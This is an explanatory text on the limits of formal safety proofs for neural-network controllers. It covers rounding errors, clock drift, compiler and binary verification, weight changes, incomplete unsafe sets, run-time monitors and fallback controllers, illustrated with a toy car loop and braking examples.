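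In the toy loop, a rounding error in the action is one more disturbance. The invariant [−1, 1] easily tolerates small errors, but [−0.2, 0.2] tolerates none. From x = 0.2, a gust of 0.1 takes the car to exactly 0.2, so any upward error takes it outside the set. The proof for [−0.2, 0.2] is correct for real numbers but does not apply to the running code. The slightly larger set [−0.21, 0.21] fixes this by tolerating errors of up to 0.005.

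Rounding can also reverse a choice between two actions whose outputs are almost equal. If each computed output may be wrong by up to δ, a verifier can assume that the controller might choose any action whose exact output is within 2δ of the largest.

Rounding in the verifier itself can also invalidate the guarantee. If the true upper bound on |x| is 1.5000001 and the verifier rounds it to 1.5, it can accept an unsafe loop. Sound interval arithmetic avoids this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Solvers for mixed-integer programs generally allow tiny violations of their constraints, so proofs that use the big-M encoding need an additional exact check to be fully rigorous.

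A model with an exact clock leaves out tiny timing errors that can become dangerous over a long run. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer counted tenths of a second and converted them to seconds with a 24-bit approximation of 1/10, which was wrong by about one part in a million. The clock was off by about 0.003 seconds after an hour, but the battery had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had grown to a third of a second.

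### Proofs about compiled code

A compiler translates the controller's source code into machine instructions, and a bug in the compiler can change what the controller does. One solution is to prove the compiler correct. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq for CompCert, a C compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

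Another solution is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. AI has recently made this much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its language model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on the widely used x86 processors, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

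EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs assume inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They guarantee that the program does not crash or misuse memory, but a controller that meets this guarantee could still steer a car off the road. For a safety proof to hold for the deployed controller, the compiled code must also return an action within a stated distance δ of the one that the verifier analysed.

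The software that the verified part runs on can fail too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with large numbers of generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the system in which the program had been verified.

### Weights that change

A proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, as it did for the version of Aurora that Eliyahu and colleagues verified. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, changes them too. If an update changed the toy controller's gain from −0.5 to −0.05, a steady wind would push the car towards x = 2 and off the road.

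Engineers can detect a changed weights file by storing a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short value that practically any change to them alters) with the proof. Each time the machine starts, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This check does not detect memory faults that occur after start-up. Flipping a single bit can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Machines that run for months therefore need error-correcting memory or repeated checks.

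Small changes to the network's weights do not always require a new proof. If the new weights never change the toy controller's action by more than 0.4 anywhere in [−1, 1], the old invariant still holds. A network verifier can check this condition by bounding the difference between the old and new networks' outputs.

### An unsafe set that leaves out harm

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that a checked proof shows only that its model meets its specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

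For example, the vancomycin controller's safety property only limits the drug's concentration, so a controller that never gives any drug would satisfy it, even though the patient could die of the infection.

Engineers cannot show by calculation that an unsafe set is complete, but they can compare it with accident reports, ask people who operate the machine, and replay recorded runs that ended badly. If such a run never enters the unsafe set, the set's definition is wrong.

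### Monitors that test the model while the machine runs

Some of the conditions can be checked while the system runs. Teuber and colleagues used ModelPlex to check networks before deployment, but it can also produce run-time monitors. Each monitor is a formula that compares the values before and after a step, and is true if the proved model allows the change.

One kind of monitor checks the controller's action, and another tests the model's assumptions by checking the resulting motion. For example, if a car's controller commands braking at 1 metre per second squared, the closing speed should fall by 0.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If it falls by only 0.06, and sensor error cannot explain the difference, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes and the monitor raises an alarm.

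The alarm threshold has to allow for sensor error. In the toy loop, a threshold of 0.2 on the residual never causes a false alarm while the assumptions hold. If there is no alarm and the sensor bound holds, the wind is at most 0.3, which the invariant tolerates, so the proof still applies.

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller can be wrong at the same time. If a metal surface hides a wall in every LiDAR scan, consecutive scans may agree with each other and with the model. Detecting that fault requires a different kind of sensor, or a map that shows the wall.

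### What remains guaranteed after an alarm

Suppose a monitor detects that an assumption failed during the step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁. If all the assumptions held until then, the proof still guarantees that x₀, …, xₜ were safe. It does not cover xₜ₊₁, which the machine has already reached by the time the monitor detects the failure.

When the car in the toy loop is in the invariant [−1, 1], a gust of up to 0.5 leaves it there. If the wind then returns to its normal range, the original proof applies again from the current state. A gust between 0.5 and 1 can take the car outside [−1, 1] but not off the road, and the larger invariant [−1.5, 1.5] still applies. A gust above 1 may push the car off the road in a single step, too soon for any reaction to the alarm to prevent it.

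If the assumption has failed permanently, the original proof no longer applies, and the machine needs a fallback controller with its own proof. Suppose the brakes now slow the car by only 0.6 metres per second squared. If the car is closing in at 8 metres per second, it now needs a gap of more than 53.3 metres to avoid a crash, instead of 32. If the original controller had let the gap shrink to 35 metres, the car would crash even if it braked fully from the moment of the alarm.

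The guarantee still holds after the alarm only if the fallback's invariant contains every state the machine can be in when the alarm sounds, including those caused by the bad step itself. In this example, the car would have to keep more than 53.3 metres from the beginning, while its brakes still worked normally. Engineers would have to allow for the weaker brakes in the original design, and the car would keep a larger gap on every trip. A slow robot on a factory floor can often just stop, so its fallback needs little room, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.
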